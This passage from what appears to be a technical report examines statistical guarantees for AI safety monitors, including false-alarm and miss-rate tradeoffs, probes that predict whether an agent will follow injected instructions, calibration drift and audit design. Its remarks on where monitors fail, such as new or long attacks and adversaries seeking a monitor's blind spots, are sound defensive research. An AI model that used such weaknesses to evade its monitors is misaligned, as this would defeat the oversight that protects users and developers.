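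A 20% false-alarm rate is also far too high for most uses. It would produce about 200,000 false alarms on the first section's million exchanges. Schirmer and colleagues also tested stricter limits. At 5% and 10%, one version of e-valuator exceeded the limit on Mistral's solutions. CRC Monitor met its average guarantee.

The model that supplies the score seems to matter more than how the monitor uses it. On FineHarm, the scores came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same dataset, and both methods caught nearly everything. On Anthropic's conversations, the scores came from Llama Guard, which had not been fine-tuned on that data, and both methods did much worse.

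### The error without a limit

Conformal risk control can limit a monitor's misses or its false alarms, but if the monitor's score separates safe from unsafe cases poorly, the rate of the other error will be high. For example, a monitor whose score is no better than chance has to flag 95% of all cases to catch 95% of the unsafe ones.

The next table uses the bell curves from the section on Anthropic's screen and sets the miss rate to 5%. The separation is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless cases, in standard deviations.

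| Separation | False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 1 | 74% | 740,000 |
| 2 | 36% | 361,000 |
| 3 | 9% | 88,000 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 9,300 |

All five monitors meet the same 5% limit, but only the last two would be of much use, even as the first stage of a cascade. A developer who needs both error rates to be low may find that no threshold achieves this, and would then need a monitor with more accurate scores.

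Schirmer and colleagues tested the limit on misses only with MATH solutions. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5. They point out that Haiku gets more problems right. That alone shouldn't raise the false alarm rate among correct solutions, but it leaves fewer mistakes to calibrate on, which makes the rule more cautious. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. They know of no other tool for monitoring language models that limits misses, so they had nothing to compare theirs with. How many false alarms such a limit would cause on harmful content is still unknown.

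They also tried a score that takes almost no extra compute. Instead of using a seven-billion-parameter model trained to check mathematics, they scored each step by the lowest probability that Mistral-7B had assigned to any of its own tokens in that step. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the checking model's scores caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the token-probability scores caught about half. The monitor kept to the limit with either score, so a developer who looked only at the guarantee would see no reason to pay for the checking model.

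The same can happen with activation probes. One of Gao's probes predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in its tool results. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it flagged nothing. It therefore met the limit but missed all 38 cases.

A limit on the overall miss rate doesn't limit the miss rate for each kind of harm either. If eight of the 99 unsafe cases involve social engineering, all four permitted misses could be among those eight, a miss rate of 50% for social engineering. Gao found a similar imbalance in false alarms. One text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14% on tasks involving the chat service Slack. A separate limit for each kind would solve this, but would require enough calibration cases of each kind.

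### When future cases differ from the calibration data

The guarantee depends on future cases resembling the calibration data. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of familiar attacks and every attack of a new kind. If one attack in ten is new, its miss rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

More calibration data of the old kind would not reveal this. Kaur points out that a perfect result on one set of cases puts no limit on the error rate for another set unless something links the two. In an extreme example, Google's averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

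A guarantee can also fail when the calibration cases differ only slightly from the cases the monitor sees later. Gao set the probe's threshold to keep false alarms below 10%, using 100 harmless calibration cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. On different tasks from the same benchmark, the probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the two sets had been alike, a rate at least this high would have occurred about 0.2% of the time. Gao therefore attributes the excess to a difference between the sets rather than to chance.

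Developers could look for such differences by comparing test prompts with live traffic. Kaur compared two harm benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But most of those queries were ordinary, so a benchmark of harmful requests should differ from them. The useful comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

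Wrong labels can invalidate a bound even if the cases are representative. Suppose a monitor misses 20 of 100 harmful cases, and the language model labelling the test cases overlooks 15 of those 20. The test then contains 85 cases labelled harmful, of which the monitor missed five, so its miss rate appears to be 5.9% instead of 20%. Even an exact interval around 5.9% would not correct for the wrong labels. Such errors are less likely in Schirmer and colleagues' mathematics tests, where the labelling model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a correct answer to compare with, but judgments about harm rarely come with one.

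Adding more labelling models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine models together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

Repeated judgments from one model can also make its error rates look too low. Zhang and Martinez used a standard statistical method to estimate a model's error rates only from its repeated judgments. The method assumes that the judgments are independent, so ten identical wrong answers count as evidence of accuracy. The method underestimated the total of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, typically by 31 percentage points. Allowing for correlation between judgments reduced the typical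 error in the estimate to 13 points.

A small number of human labels can correct some of this. For models that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, labelling five to seven answers cut the error in the estimated share of right answers from 29 percentage points to 3. Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled answers to match the overall mix of right and wrong, which a developer couldn't do in practice, so the true benefit is probably smaller. The labels also didn't help the models judge individual answers, so human labels can improve an estimate of how much harm a monitor misses without helping it catch more.

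People who adapt to a monitor look for the cases it misses, so a bound based on earlier cases does not cover them.

### Keeping a bound current

A bound describes the monitor, target and traffic at the time of the test. Random audits such as OpenAI's can show whether it still holds, but rare harm makes them weak. Suppose a monitor flags 90 harmful exchanges in a million, and people check a random 10,000 of the exchanges it let through. If they find no harm, there could still be about 300 harmful exchanges among the rest, so the monitor's recall could be as low as

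90 / (90 + 300) = 23%

The audit would have to cover about a quarter of all traffic to show that the monitor missed no more than ten cases. Sampling more heavily just below the monitor's threshold finds more misses for the same work. The estimate stays valid if the developer weights each case to reflect its chance of selection and still samples some of the traffic with the least suspicious scores.

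Developers can also regularly test the monitor on new harmful cases written by people who haven't seen the calibration set. A small test detects only large changes in the miss rate. Suppose the miss rate was 5% and the developer investigates after ten or more misses in 100 new cases. The developer would investigate about 3% of the time if the miss rate hadn't changed, and only about 55% of the time if it had doubled to 10%.

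Frequent checks raise the chance that at least one bound is wrong. A developer who calculates a new 95% bound every week for a year has a 93% chance of getting at least one wrong, if each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Schirmer and colleagues list methods designed for continuous checking, including confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all times simultaneously. Only some versions of these methods need labels for new cases.

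The threshold can also be raised or lowered after each observed error. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, a method of this kind that controls the average error over the long run without assuming that future cases resemble past ones. The error rate can still be high in a given month. Adjusting the threshold this way works well for false alarms, since users complain about them, but a developer doesn't learn about most misses unless somebody audits the traffic.

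Some changes require recalibrating the monitor even before an audit finds a problem. A new version of the target can change the activations a probe reads, and a new policy changes which cases count as harmful. Between calibrations, the developer can track the distribution of the monitor's scores and the share of traffic it flags, which needs no labels and takes almost no extra work. A sudden shift in either is a reason to label new cases, although attacks that look like ordinary traffic would not cause such a shift.
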